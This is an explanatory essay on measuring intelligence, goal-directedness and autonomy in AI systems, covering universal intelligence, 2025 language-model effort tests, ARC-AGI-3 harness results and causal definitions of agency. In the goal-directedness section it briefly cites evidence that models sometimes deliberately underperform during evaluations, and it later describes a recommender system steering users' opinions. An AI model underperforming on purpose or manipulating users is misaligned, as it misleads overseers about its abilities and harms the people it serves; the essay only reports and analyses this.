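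Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summing over every environment μ in *E*.

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its *universal intelligence*. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected return in environment μ. The goal has no separate symbol because each environment includes the rule for assigning rewards.

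The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, roughly the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 12 bits counts a quarter as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and this is the correct answer on an intelligence test, even though a certain fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

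The formula gives IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score because it fails at everything except chess. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards scores higher, because most environments have some regularity it can exploit. This ranking fits the informal definition, but it doesn't show which program is better at chess.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition rather than a test, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the formula as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Testers have to estimate Υ from a sample of environments.

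A deeper problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter partly answer this by pointing out that any such machine can simulate any other using a translating program. If that program is *q* bits long, changing machines adds at most *q* bits to the complexity of any environment. But a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admit that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

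Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, how much an agent's universal intelligence can depend on the choice of reference machine. They consider AIXI, an idealised agent with the highest possible universal intelligence on a given machine. They then construct an environment where an agent gets no further reward if its first action matches AIXI's, and the highest reward for ever if it does anything else. A different reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

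Leike and Hutter call some of the machines they use unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule them out. Requiring the chosen machine and some standard machine to simulate each other with short programs would reduce the problem, but somebody would still have to choose the standard machine.

Even people who agreed on a machine might not accept giving simpler environments more weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few simpler ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

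Leike and Hutter prove that no policy dominates any other when the set of environments includes every computable one, so agents can't be ranked without weights by treating environments as dimensions and comparing agents by dominance. Any two different policies choose different actions after some history. One can build an environment that reproduces that history, then rewards the first policy's choice forever and gives the second policy nothing. Swapping the rewards makes the second policy win.

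We can still meaningfully say that A is more competent than B at delivering parcels in a dry town, because the goal, the environments and the weights are all stated and anyone can check the result. A comparison of competence needs all three.

### Trying and being able

Competence can be low because a system lacks skill or because it doesn't pursue the goal. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* makes the related argument that benchmarks of AI agents conflate intelligence with agency by measuring reasoning ability and task completion rates. Two recent measures are designed to isolate pursuit of the goal.

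*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a certain goal. Because the system may pursue that goal imperfectly, the paper constructs a prediction for each of a range of success levels, and makes each prediction as random as its level allows. The score is the accuracy of the best-fitting prediction minus the accuracy of a purely random one.

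In their example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and goes towards it with a probability of 0.8. The best prediction gives the correct direction a probability of 0.8 as well. Its average accuracy, measured by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did, is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A coin toss would score ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. In bits, the scores are about 0.28 and 1.

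A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. It is as incompetent as possible at getting cheese, but the goal predicts its behaviour perfectly once the sign is reversed. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative score instead. Easier successes also score lower. When they enlarged the target area in a small grid world from one square to as many as four, the best policy's score fell because more policies would have reached the target by luck.

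This measure still doesn't fully separate how hard an agent tries from how able it is. A mouse with a blocked nose might try its best and go the right way 80% of the time. Another mouse with a perfect nose might go towards the cheese three times in five and otherwise pick a side at random, which also takes it the right way 80% of the time. If the calculation uses only the cheese's position and the mouse's movement, both score 0.19, although the first is trying much harder. In another experiment in the grid world, the score fell towards zero as the policy became more random, so a low score could reflect either clumsiness or indifference.

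Tom Everitt, who worked on that paper, later helped to design a measure that takes ability into account. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the capabilities it has towards a given goal. Their formula is

GD = (R(actual) − R(random)) / (R(full) − R(random)),

where R(actual) is the model's average return, R(random) is the return from acting at random, and R(full) is the return the model would get if it made full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and a score of 0 means that the model does no better than chance.

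For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, whose heights are random between 5 and 10 cm. Picking two blocks at random gives an average of 15 cm, and always picking the tallest two gives 17.5 cm. The model measures blocks imperfectly, so its towers would average 17 cm if it used its skill fully, but they actually average 16.5 cm. Its regret is 1 cm, half from poor measurement and half from not fully using its skill. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

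### The 2025 tests of language models

R(full) is hard to find. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that divide into parts, tested each model on the parts separately, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had separately. For the tower, they asked a model to estimate the height of one block using as many measurements as it wanted. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so repeated measurements allowed a more accurate estimate. They recorded the errors in the model's final estimates, then simulated a builder that made the same errors and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

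Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four main tasks in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each task. In Information Gathering, the model built the tall tower. In Cognitive Effort, it was told the heights of the blocks and had to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In Plan and Execute, it also had to build the two towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace the chosen one and a 20% chance that a Wikipedia passage would appear as a distraction. The Combined task also withheld the heights.

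Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls small enough to be uncertain. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without doing so. The larger tasks' longer transcripts did not explain the drop.

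Plan and Execute gives the clearest evidence that a model's effort toward a goal can differ from its ability to achieve it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was their only task, but did no better than the other models in the full task, so they received lower scores for goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes in the full task, but scored very highly because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed.

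The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly on a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed far below its estimated ability.

The weakest point is the estimate of ability, which assumes that a model makes a full effort on the small tasks. If a model makes less effort there too, it will seem less able than it is, making R(full) too low and goal-directedness too high. Deliberate underperformance would have the same effect, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes underperform during evaluations. The method also assumes that a model can work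 out how to combine the parts, since otherwise poor planning would look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

They also measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and taking only one measurement could serve that goal well. They ran all the tests in one simple world of blocks, excluded runs in which the model did not finish in a reasonable number of steps, and left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's responses. The models they tested are now well behind the best available, so the results are better evidence that one can measure effort separately from ability than about current systems.

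### One model with two harnesses

In September 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

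The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting.

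| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting with the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, also benefited from such features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

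The scores therefore measure the competence of a model together with its harness. The harness determines how much of the past reaches the model, so changing it can change the policy even though the model stays the same. ARC Prize treats the two results as measuring different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it. One could instead argue that the higher score reveals Astra's real ability, much as a person who lost all memory between moves would play chess below their true strength.

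On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, a difference that must come largely from the models, so Astra's higher score on a different harness doesn't show that the harness supplies the skill. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the effect of a better model with that of a different harness. The scores also don't establish competence outside games of this kind. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

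ARC Prize tested two agents in the same environments if the harness is part of the agent, or one agent in two sets of environments if the harness is part of the environment. Either way, a score reported without naming the harness is incomplete, and ARC Prize plans to publish both results with the harness clearly labelled.

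## Autonomy and the source of a system's behaviour

A system can be highly competent and still do nothing until somebody asks it to. For example, a chess engine that waits for its user to type in a position lacks some form of autonomy, because its activity starts with the user.

The word "autonomy" combines the Greek for "self" and "law". Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, reviewed its uses in research on artificial life and cognition, and found that most concern self-governance but differ over what it involves. Boden (2008), in *Autonomy*, introduced a journal issue meant to clarify the concept, and warned readers not to expect the clarifications to be equivalent or even consistent.

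### Five senses of autonomy

In one sense, an autonomous system is *self-starting*, meaning it begins to act without a prompt. This is Dung's minimal level of autonomy. A computer-controlled video game character that keeps moving around reaches this level, but a television does not, because it stays off until someone turns it on.

Dung's higher level adds *reliance on learning*. Dung argues that if a designer has built in most of a system's dispositions, the designer still largely controls what it does. This argument doesn't carry over well to organisms. A spider spins its web by instinct, but nobody designed the spider, so its instincts don't put it under a designer's control. Learning also doesn't guarantee independence from a designer, who can choose what the system learns from. Dung's more careful test is whether a system can develop behaviours and goals that its designer did not intentionally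 give it.

A system can also be the *source of its actions*. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, Abel and colleagues trace the fall to the ball and its operator, whereas a bird's flapping begins in the bird. They mention the energy behind the movement, but energy is an imperfect guide, since a person in an electric wheelchair moves on battery power but still decides to cross the room. Abel and colleagues also point out that whether a system counts as the source depends on which variables the causal description includes. If a description of a thermostat includes only the room's temperature and the boiler's state, the temperature seems to cause every switch. Adding the set point shows that something inside the device matters too, although somebody else may have chosen it.

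Followers of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela use "autonomous" in a more demanding sense, for a system that produces and maintains itself. Hila (2025), in *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction*, gives three conditions: the system makes a semipermeable boundary between itself and its surroundings, a network of reactions inside the boundary keeps remaking it, and the boundary keeps those reactions going. A living cell does this with its membrane. Tornadoes also organise themselves, but Hila doesn't count them as autonomous.

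Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it operates without human approval or help, which is a much easier standard to meet. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, observes that people stay involved with autonomous systems to varying degrees, for safety and accountability, because nobody understands clearly enough what the systems can do. Froese and colleagues cite the objection that the engineers' usage includes machines whose designers specified every move in advance. A washing machine, for example, would count as autonomous because it completes its whole cycle without human approval.

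The table gives rough verdicts on the six test cases, assuming again that the chess engine learned by playing against itself.

| System | Self-starting | Relies on learning | Source of its actions | Maintains itself | Needs no approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling rock | no | no | no | no | trivially |
| Thermostat | once installed | no | arguable | no | yes |
| Bacterium | yes | hardly | yes | yes | yes |
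| Chess engine | no | yes | arguable | no | no, the user decides |
| Chat model | no | yes | arguable | no | for its replies |
| Model with tools | after a first instruction | yes | arguable | no | depends on the harness |

The bacterium and the chess engine differ in every column. For the model with tools, autonomy in one sense can easily change while the others stay the same. Many harnesses have a setting that requires a person to confirm each command before it runs. Turning it off gives the system more autonomy in the engineers' sense, but the system has learned nothing new and is no better at keeping itself in existence.

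Froese and colleagues group these senses into *constitutive autonomy*, which is self-production, and *behavioural autonomy*, which covers everything that concerns a system's outward behaviour. They argue that behavioural criteria are often so easy to meet that they risk making the concept meaningless, while the constitutive criterion excludes almost every artificial system. Varela also held that a system either produces itself or doesn't, though Froese and colleagues discuss later proposals that allow degrees, based for example on how much a system contributes to its own persistence. They recommend treating constitutive and behavioural autonomy as separate dimensions. This seems right, but the behavioural dimension needs dividing further, since the chess engine and the thermostat differ within it.

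### Predicting a system from its own past

Two measures try to put a number on self-determination, which is closest to being the source of one's actions. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, offer one of them as a tentative proposal. It is the mutual information between a system's consecutive states, given the past of its environment. In essentially the form that appears in Albantakis (2021), *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, the formula is

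*A*ₘ = H(*S*ₜ | *E*ₜ₋₁, …, *E*ₜ₋ₘ) − H(*S*ₜ | *S*ₜ₋₁, *E*ₜ₋₁, …, *E*ₜ₋ₘ),

where *S*ₜ is the system's state at time *t*, *E*ₜ₋₁ is the environment's state one step earlier, and *m* is the number of past environmental states included. The first term is the uncertainty about the system's next state for an observer who knows only the environment's recent past. The second term is the uncertainty that remains when the observer also knows the system's previous state. If the system's own past is a great help, *A*ₘ is large.

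Four simple systems, each with two states, serve as examples for *m* = 1. The first is a street lamp that turns on whenever its sensor detects darkness. The second is a small animal that is either moving or resting, and each second it stays in the same state with probability 0.9, whatever happens around it. The third is a device that tosses a fair coin at every step. The fourth is a lamp with a push-button that switches it between on and off, and at each step somebody presses the button with probability one half.

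| System | Uncertainty given the environment's past | Uncertainty given its own past as well | *A*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street lamp | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Animal | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Coin-tossing device | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Push-button lamp | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The first three results are sensible. The street lamp's state depends only on its surroundings and the coin-tossing device's state is random, so neither system determines its own next state. The animal's persistence gives it 0.53 bits, the same amount that the noisy disk drive carried per bit read.

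The push-button lamp gets the highest score of the four, although it never changes unless somebody presses the button. Neither its previous state alone nor the button press alone helps to predict its next state, but together they determine it. Bertschinger and colleagues call such interactions synergetic and acknowledge that they are a problem, because one can't attribute the outcome to the system or the environment alone.

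The other difficulty arises when the system affects its environment. For example, a lighthouse might switch between lit and dark at every step, with the sea around it as its environment. An observer who knows whether the water was lit a moment ago can predict the lamp perfectly, so *A*₁ is zero, even though the sea has no effect on the lamp. For systems in full control of their environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment's past and using the plain mutual information between consecutive states. This gives the lighthouse 1 bit. But the same formula gives the push-button lamp zero, so the result depends heavily on which version is used.

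A thermostat falls between these cases because it and the room affect each other, so neither formula can be used to tell which of the two produced a correlation. Bertschinger and colleagues propose a causal version of the measure for cases where it is known how the parts interact. Albantakis describes this version as based on interventions instead of observations. For example, changing the state of the lighthouse's mechanism would disturb its rhythm, but shining a searchlight on the water would not. The causal version still does not resolve the problem of synergy.

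### Granger autonomy

The neuroscientist Anil Seth bases his measure of autonomy on an idea from economics. One series of measurements *Granger-causes* another if its past improves predictions of the other's future beyond what the other's own past allows. In *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (2007), Seth reverses the comparison and defines a variable's *G-autonomy* as how much its own past improves predictions of its future beyond what external variables allow.

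Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, state the calculation as a comparison of two linear regressions. One predicts the variable *X* from the past of the external variables *Z*, with an error ε. The other predicts *X* from the past of both *X* and *Z*, with an error ε′. For a single variable, the formula is

G-autonomy = ln (var(ε) / var(ε′)),

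where var is the variance, the average squared size of the error. If the past of *X* adds nothing, the two variances are equal and the G-autonomy is ln 1 = 0.

For example, suppose that an animal's speed, measured as a deviation from its average, is always 0.8 times its previous value plus random noise with a variance of 1, and that nothing outside affects it. If we ignore the animal's past, the best prediction is the average, and the variance of the error is the variance of the speed, 1 / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 2.78. Using the past reduces the error to the noise, which has a variance of 1. The G-autonomy is therefore ln(2.78 / 1) ≈ 1.02. With a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.8, it would be about 0.29.

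In *Quantification of causal interactions in complex systems*, Vančo (2012) constructs artificial signals for testing such methods. One signal equals 0.35 times another signal's value two steps earlier, plus noise. Its theoretical score is zero because its own past does not help predict it once the other signal is known.

The two measures are closely related. Barrett and colleagues show that for normally distributed data, Granger causality is exactly twice the corresponding quantity in information theory. By the same reasoning, the animal's G-autonomy of 1.02 is twice its *A*₁, which is 0.51 in natural units, or about 0.74 bits. Seth's measure is practical because ordinary regression can estimate it from continuous recordings, but it can miss nonlinear dependence when the data aren't normally distributed.

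Seth's later paper, *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), applies the measure to a simulation of predation and finds that evolutionary adaptation increases autonomy. This is some evidence that G-autonomy can accompany better-adapted behaviour, but it doesn't show that a high score is a sign of agency, since other systems might score highly for different reasons.

### The sealed clock

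A clock in a sealed case has a single hand that moves forward one hour at a time, and nothing outside affects it. An observer who knows the environment's past but not when the clock was started faces twelve equally likely positions, or log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits of uncertainty. If the observer also knows the hand's previous position, no uncertainty remains, so the clock scores 3.58 bits, compared with 0.53 for the animal. A clock that also shows minutes has 720 positions and scores about 9.49 bits per step.

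Albantakis notes that the second term in the formula is always zero for a deterministic system. The score of such a system therefore measures only how hard it is to predict from outside. G-autonomy favours the clock even more. The steadier a pendulum swings, the smaller the error in predicting it from its past. As that error approaches zero, the score rises without limit, so a steady enough clock would score higher than any animal.

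The clock's high score depends partly on the observer's ignorance. If the sealed clock's environment includes an accurate clock, the observer can read the hour from that, and *A*₁ falls to zero, although nothing inside the sealed clock has changed. Barrett and colleagues describe the same effect in G-autonomy, where an autonomous variable seems to lose its autonomy when someone adds an exact duplicate to the system. Their remedy is to measure the two jointly. The causal version of the measure would restore the sealed clock's score without joint measurement, because the clock determines its own states, in that moving its hand changes what it shows next but moving the other clock's hand doesn't.

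The clock still doesn't seem to be an agent. If its hand falls behind, it does nothing to catch up, and if the house burns down, it keeps running until the heat destroys it. It doesn't seek or maintain any outcome. Being the source of one's actions is only one of the conditions that Abel and colleagues take from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition of agency, and the clock shows why others are necessary.

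The clock's independence also prevents it from acting well. Suppose the small animal that either moves or rests acquires a useful reflex that makes it always move when a predator appears, which happens at random in one second out of ten. Its score falls from 0.53 to about 0.42 bits, because its surroundings now determine part of its behaviour. The lower score is correct for a measure of self-determination, but a measure of agency should not penalise an animal for running away, which is a good reason to keep self-determination and agency separate. Albantakis likewise distinguishes three aspects of autonomy: a system's determination of its own states, its closure to its environment and the internal control of its actions.

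Another measure, which Albantakis credits to Bertschinger and Olbrich, is designed for closure that isn't just isolation. It subtracts *A*ₘ from the mutual information between consecutive states, and is meant to capture how far a system models its environment. The sealed clock scores 3.58 − 3.58 = 0, as intended. But if somebody sets the clock correctly before sealing it, its hand matches the position of the sun, so *A*₁ falls to zero and the new measure rises to 3.58 bits. The clock still can't detect the sun, so the measure can be high even when a system matches its environment statistically without any contact with it.

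Some accounts of autonomy avoid the problem by requiring contact with the environment. In *What is Autonomy?*, an autonomous system uses its own information to change itself and its environment in ways that help it survive, and it responds to stimuli from both. The paper contrasts this with earlier accounts, including those based on self-production, that treated autonomous systems as closed to information. In *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) also hold that autonomy has an interactive side as well as a constitutive one. A sealed clock fails both requirements. These accounts fit agents better, but they include some responsiveness in the definition of autonomy. It is clearer to call the clock autonomous in a narrow sense and say that agency requires more.

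### Adding a timer

A chat model that acts only when prompted is not self-starting. Suppose a programmer adds a timer that sends it the message "Check the inbox and deal with anything urgent" every hour. The model and timer together are self-starting, although the model's parameters have not changed.

The result is especially awkward for Dung's account. A chat model has learned nearly everything it can do, so self-starting may be all it lacks for his higher level of autonomy. A few lines of code would then take it from no autonomy to a high level, and a difference so easy to remove doesn't look like an important fact about the model.

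A defender of the claim can answer that it was about the model, which still waits for prompts, and that the model and timer together are a different system, which may well be self-starting. This reply is consistent, and the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues shows how much depends on whether the timer counts as part of the system. Suppose that the timer prompts the model every other minute, so that the model alternates between active and idle, and that nothing else nearby keeps time. If the timer is part of the system, the system's past predicts whether it will be active next, and *A*₁ is 1 bit. If the timer belongs to the environment, its signals determine whether the model will be active next, and *A*₁ is zero. But the reply makes the claim less interesting, because people who ask whether an AI system is autonomous usually want to know about everything that is running, including the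 timer.

The defender could instead deny that even the combination starts itself. Somebody chose the hour and wrote the message, so each prompt is really a delayed instruction from that person. Similarly, a television that comes on at seven because its owner set it the night before doesn't start itself. This argument has some force, but a person also launches the video game whose characters Dung regards as self-starting. Being started by a person therefore can't by itself disqualify a process, and the defender needs another reason to treat the timer differently.

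The best reason available is that the hourly prompt arrives whether the model has finished its work or left it half done. An animal also has internal clocks it didn't choose, but it gets hungry sooner after a small meal than after a large one, and hunger sends it looking for food. A defender can therefore require that a system's own state, including what it has done and still has to do, affect when it acts. The television and the hourly timer both fail this test.

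Some combinations of model and harness would pass this test. A harness could let the model choose when to run next, so that it returns ten minutes after sending an urgent question and a week after a routine one. The programmer still supplies the clock, much as evolution supplied the animal's, but the timing now depends on the model's earlier decisions. The original example doesn't refute this version of the claim, because a model that runs only when prompted lacks autonomy and adding a fixed timer doesn't change that. But letting the model choose its own timing takes only a small change to the harness, so the claim gives no reason to think that the model itself is incapable of autonomy.

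## Responsiveness to changes in the world

A sealed clock does not respond to anything outside its case, while a doorbell responds whenever somebody presses it. Neither would change its behaviour if that behaviour stopped having its usual effect. The doorbell would keep ringing at every press even if nobody came to the door. But a dog that scratches at the door to go out will usually give up or start barking if scratching stops working.

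The doorbell only *reacts to an input*. The dog is also *sensitive to consequences*, meaning it changes its behaviour when the results of its actions change. A dog may stop scratching for a good reason without having any view about that reason, but people can also *respond to reasons as reasons*. For example, a visitor who stops knocking because the neighbours are asleep can recognise that their sleep counts against knocking, weigh it against the urgency of the visit, and defend the decision afterwards.

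The best-known account of responsiveness to reasons comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they ask what kind of control makes people morally responsible for their actions, and divide it into *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, and *reactivity*, the capacity to act on them. Receptivity has to follow an understandable pattern. Somebody who would refuse to pay £50 for a ticket because of the price, but would pay £100 for the same seat, doesn't really grasp price as a reason. The requirement for reactivity is much weaker. The process behind the action only has to be one that would, in some possible situation, lead the person to act on a good reason to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza require so little because people often see a good reason, ignore it, and are still responsible. The philosopher Alfred Mele objects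 that the requirement is too weak, since a man so afraid of the outdoors that only a fire would make him leave his house seems to meet it.

The boundary between sensitivity to consequences and responsiveness to reasons is disputed. Dung discusses an argument by Patrick Butlin that some reinforcement learning systems already act for reasons, because they represent what their actions lead to and how valuable the results are, and choose accordingly. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control, which doesn't include the ability to reflect on one's reasons. Sensitivity to consequences is easier to test than responsiveness to reasons, because an experimenter can change what an action leads to and see whether the behaviour changes.

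### Causal graphs and the sprinkler

A *causal graph* represents each variable as a node and draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to keep it green, an arrow runs from the node for whether the sprinkler is on to the node for how green the grass is. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. If a neighbour turns on the sprinkler, the grass gets greener, but if the neighbour paints the grass green, the sprinkler doesn't turn on. Interventions like these are needed to show which way the arrow points, because correlation is symmetric.

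This graph would look the same if a timer controlled the sprinkler, so it doesn't show why the sprinkler comes on. MacDermott and colleagues therefore give each variable a second node, a *mechanism node*, which represents how that variable depends on its causes. The sprinkler's mechanism is Mr Jones's watering policy, and the grass's mechanism is how the grass responds to water. If somebody replaced the lawn with grass that needs no watering, Mr Jones would stop watering once he knew, so the graph needs an arrow from the grass's mechanism to his policy. A timer would keep watering, so its graph has no such arrow.

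MacDermott and colleagues describe this as a kind of backwards causality, because the consequence of watering seems to drive the watering. Mr Jones is actually acting on what he has learned about how water affects his grass. He therefore can't adapt to a change that comes too late to affect his policy. They call such a change a *post-policy intervention*, in contrast to a *pre-policy intervention*, which an agent can take into account when settling on a policy. If Mr Jones waters as usual on the day his neighbour secretly paints the grass, that isn't evidence that he waters without a purpose.

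### How to discover an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a definition: an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a plug would, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on what it would do if things were different, as well as what it actually does.

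Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it lands in the square it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips into the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. The table shows what happens to these chances when an experimenter changes the ice, the placing of the cheese, or both.

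| Chance of landing where it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants the cheese and has had time to learn about each change will go right in the first and last rows and left in the others.

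The method starts with variables and the mechanism behind each. Here the variables, with their mechanisms in parentheses, are the mouse's choice (its decision rule), its position (the slipperiness of the ice) and whether it gets the cheese (the cheese's placement). The experimenter holds all but two of these six items fixed, varies one of the two, and draws an arrow if the other changes. Repeating this for every pair gives the whole graph, including arrows from the ice's slipperiness and the cheese's placement to the mouse's decision rule.

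The experimenter next tests what the mouse wants for its own sake. When the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model to disconnect, so the mouse still responds to the cheese's location. The experimenter then makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to its position. The mouse also stops responding to the cheese's location, which shows that it was responding because of what its choice could bring about. An arrow that passes both checks is a *terminal* arrow.

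A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a *utility* (something the agent wants for its own sake) if its mechanism sends one. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In this example, the method correctly finds one agent, whose decision is which way to go and whose utility is getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer under five assumptions:

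- Each agent's decisions affect its own utilities, and no two agents' decisions and utilities are connected in a way that makes them look like one agent.
- Every agent responds optimally to every intervention on a mechanism, which also means that it knows about the intervention.
- An agent that has several equally good decision rules always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that adapt in the way terminal arrows represent.
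- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

Optimal behaviour is the least realistic of these assumptions, since it rules out most people and animals. But finding an agent's decisions doesn't require it. The model only has to include something the agent wants or a means to it, and the experimenter needs an intervention that changes the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. The method may then also label some things as decisions that aren't. It makes other mistakes when the assumption about separate agents fails. For example, if a robot assistant shares its user's goal, the method counts the two as one agent.

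The method can reveal influence that an ordinary causal graph leaves out. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that picks content to maximise predicted clicks, using a model of the user's original opinions. Under an earlier analysis, such a system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if engineers built the predictions from past users' clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would change the predictions and therefore the system's policy. The system would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though it never observes the user's new opinions.

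### Frozen policies

Surprisingly, an installed thermostat is not an agent under this definition. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently if heaters worked that way, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning similarly. The training process adapts to changes in the environment, but the resulting policy generally doesn't, because nothing updates it after training. They take this to show that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

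Agents' responsiveness to change differs partly in timescale. MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's classification of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. A species may grow warmer fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. Both can reasonably be called adaptation, but only the person adapts as an individual. The fur is an adaptation of the species, and that evolution doesn't make a particular animal more responsive.

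A trained policy that takes the whole history as input can include instructions for what to do when the consequences change. For example, a player who counts heads and adjusts the next guess to match the count follows a single fixed rule, but still responds when somebody swaps the coins. Language models can likewise learn some things from a prompt while their parameters stay the same. To find out whether such a system is sensitive to consequences, one has to change them, let the system observe the change, and see what it does.

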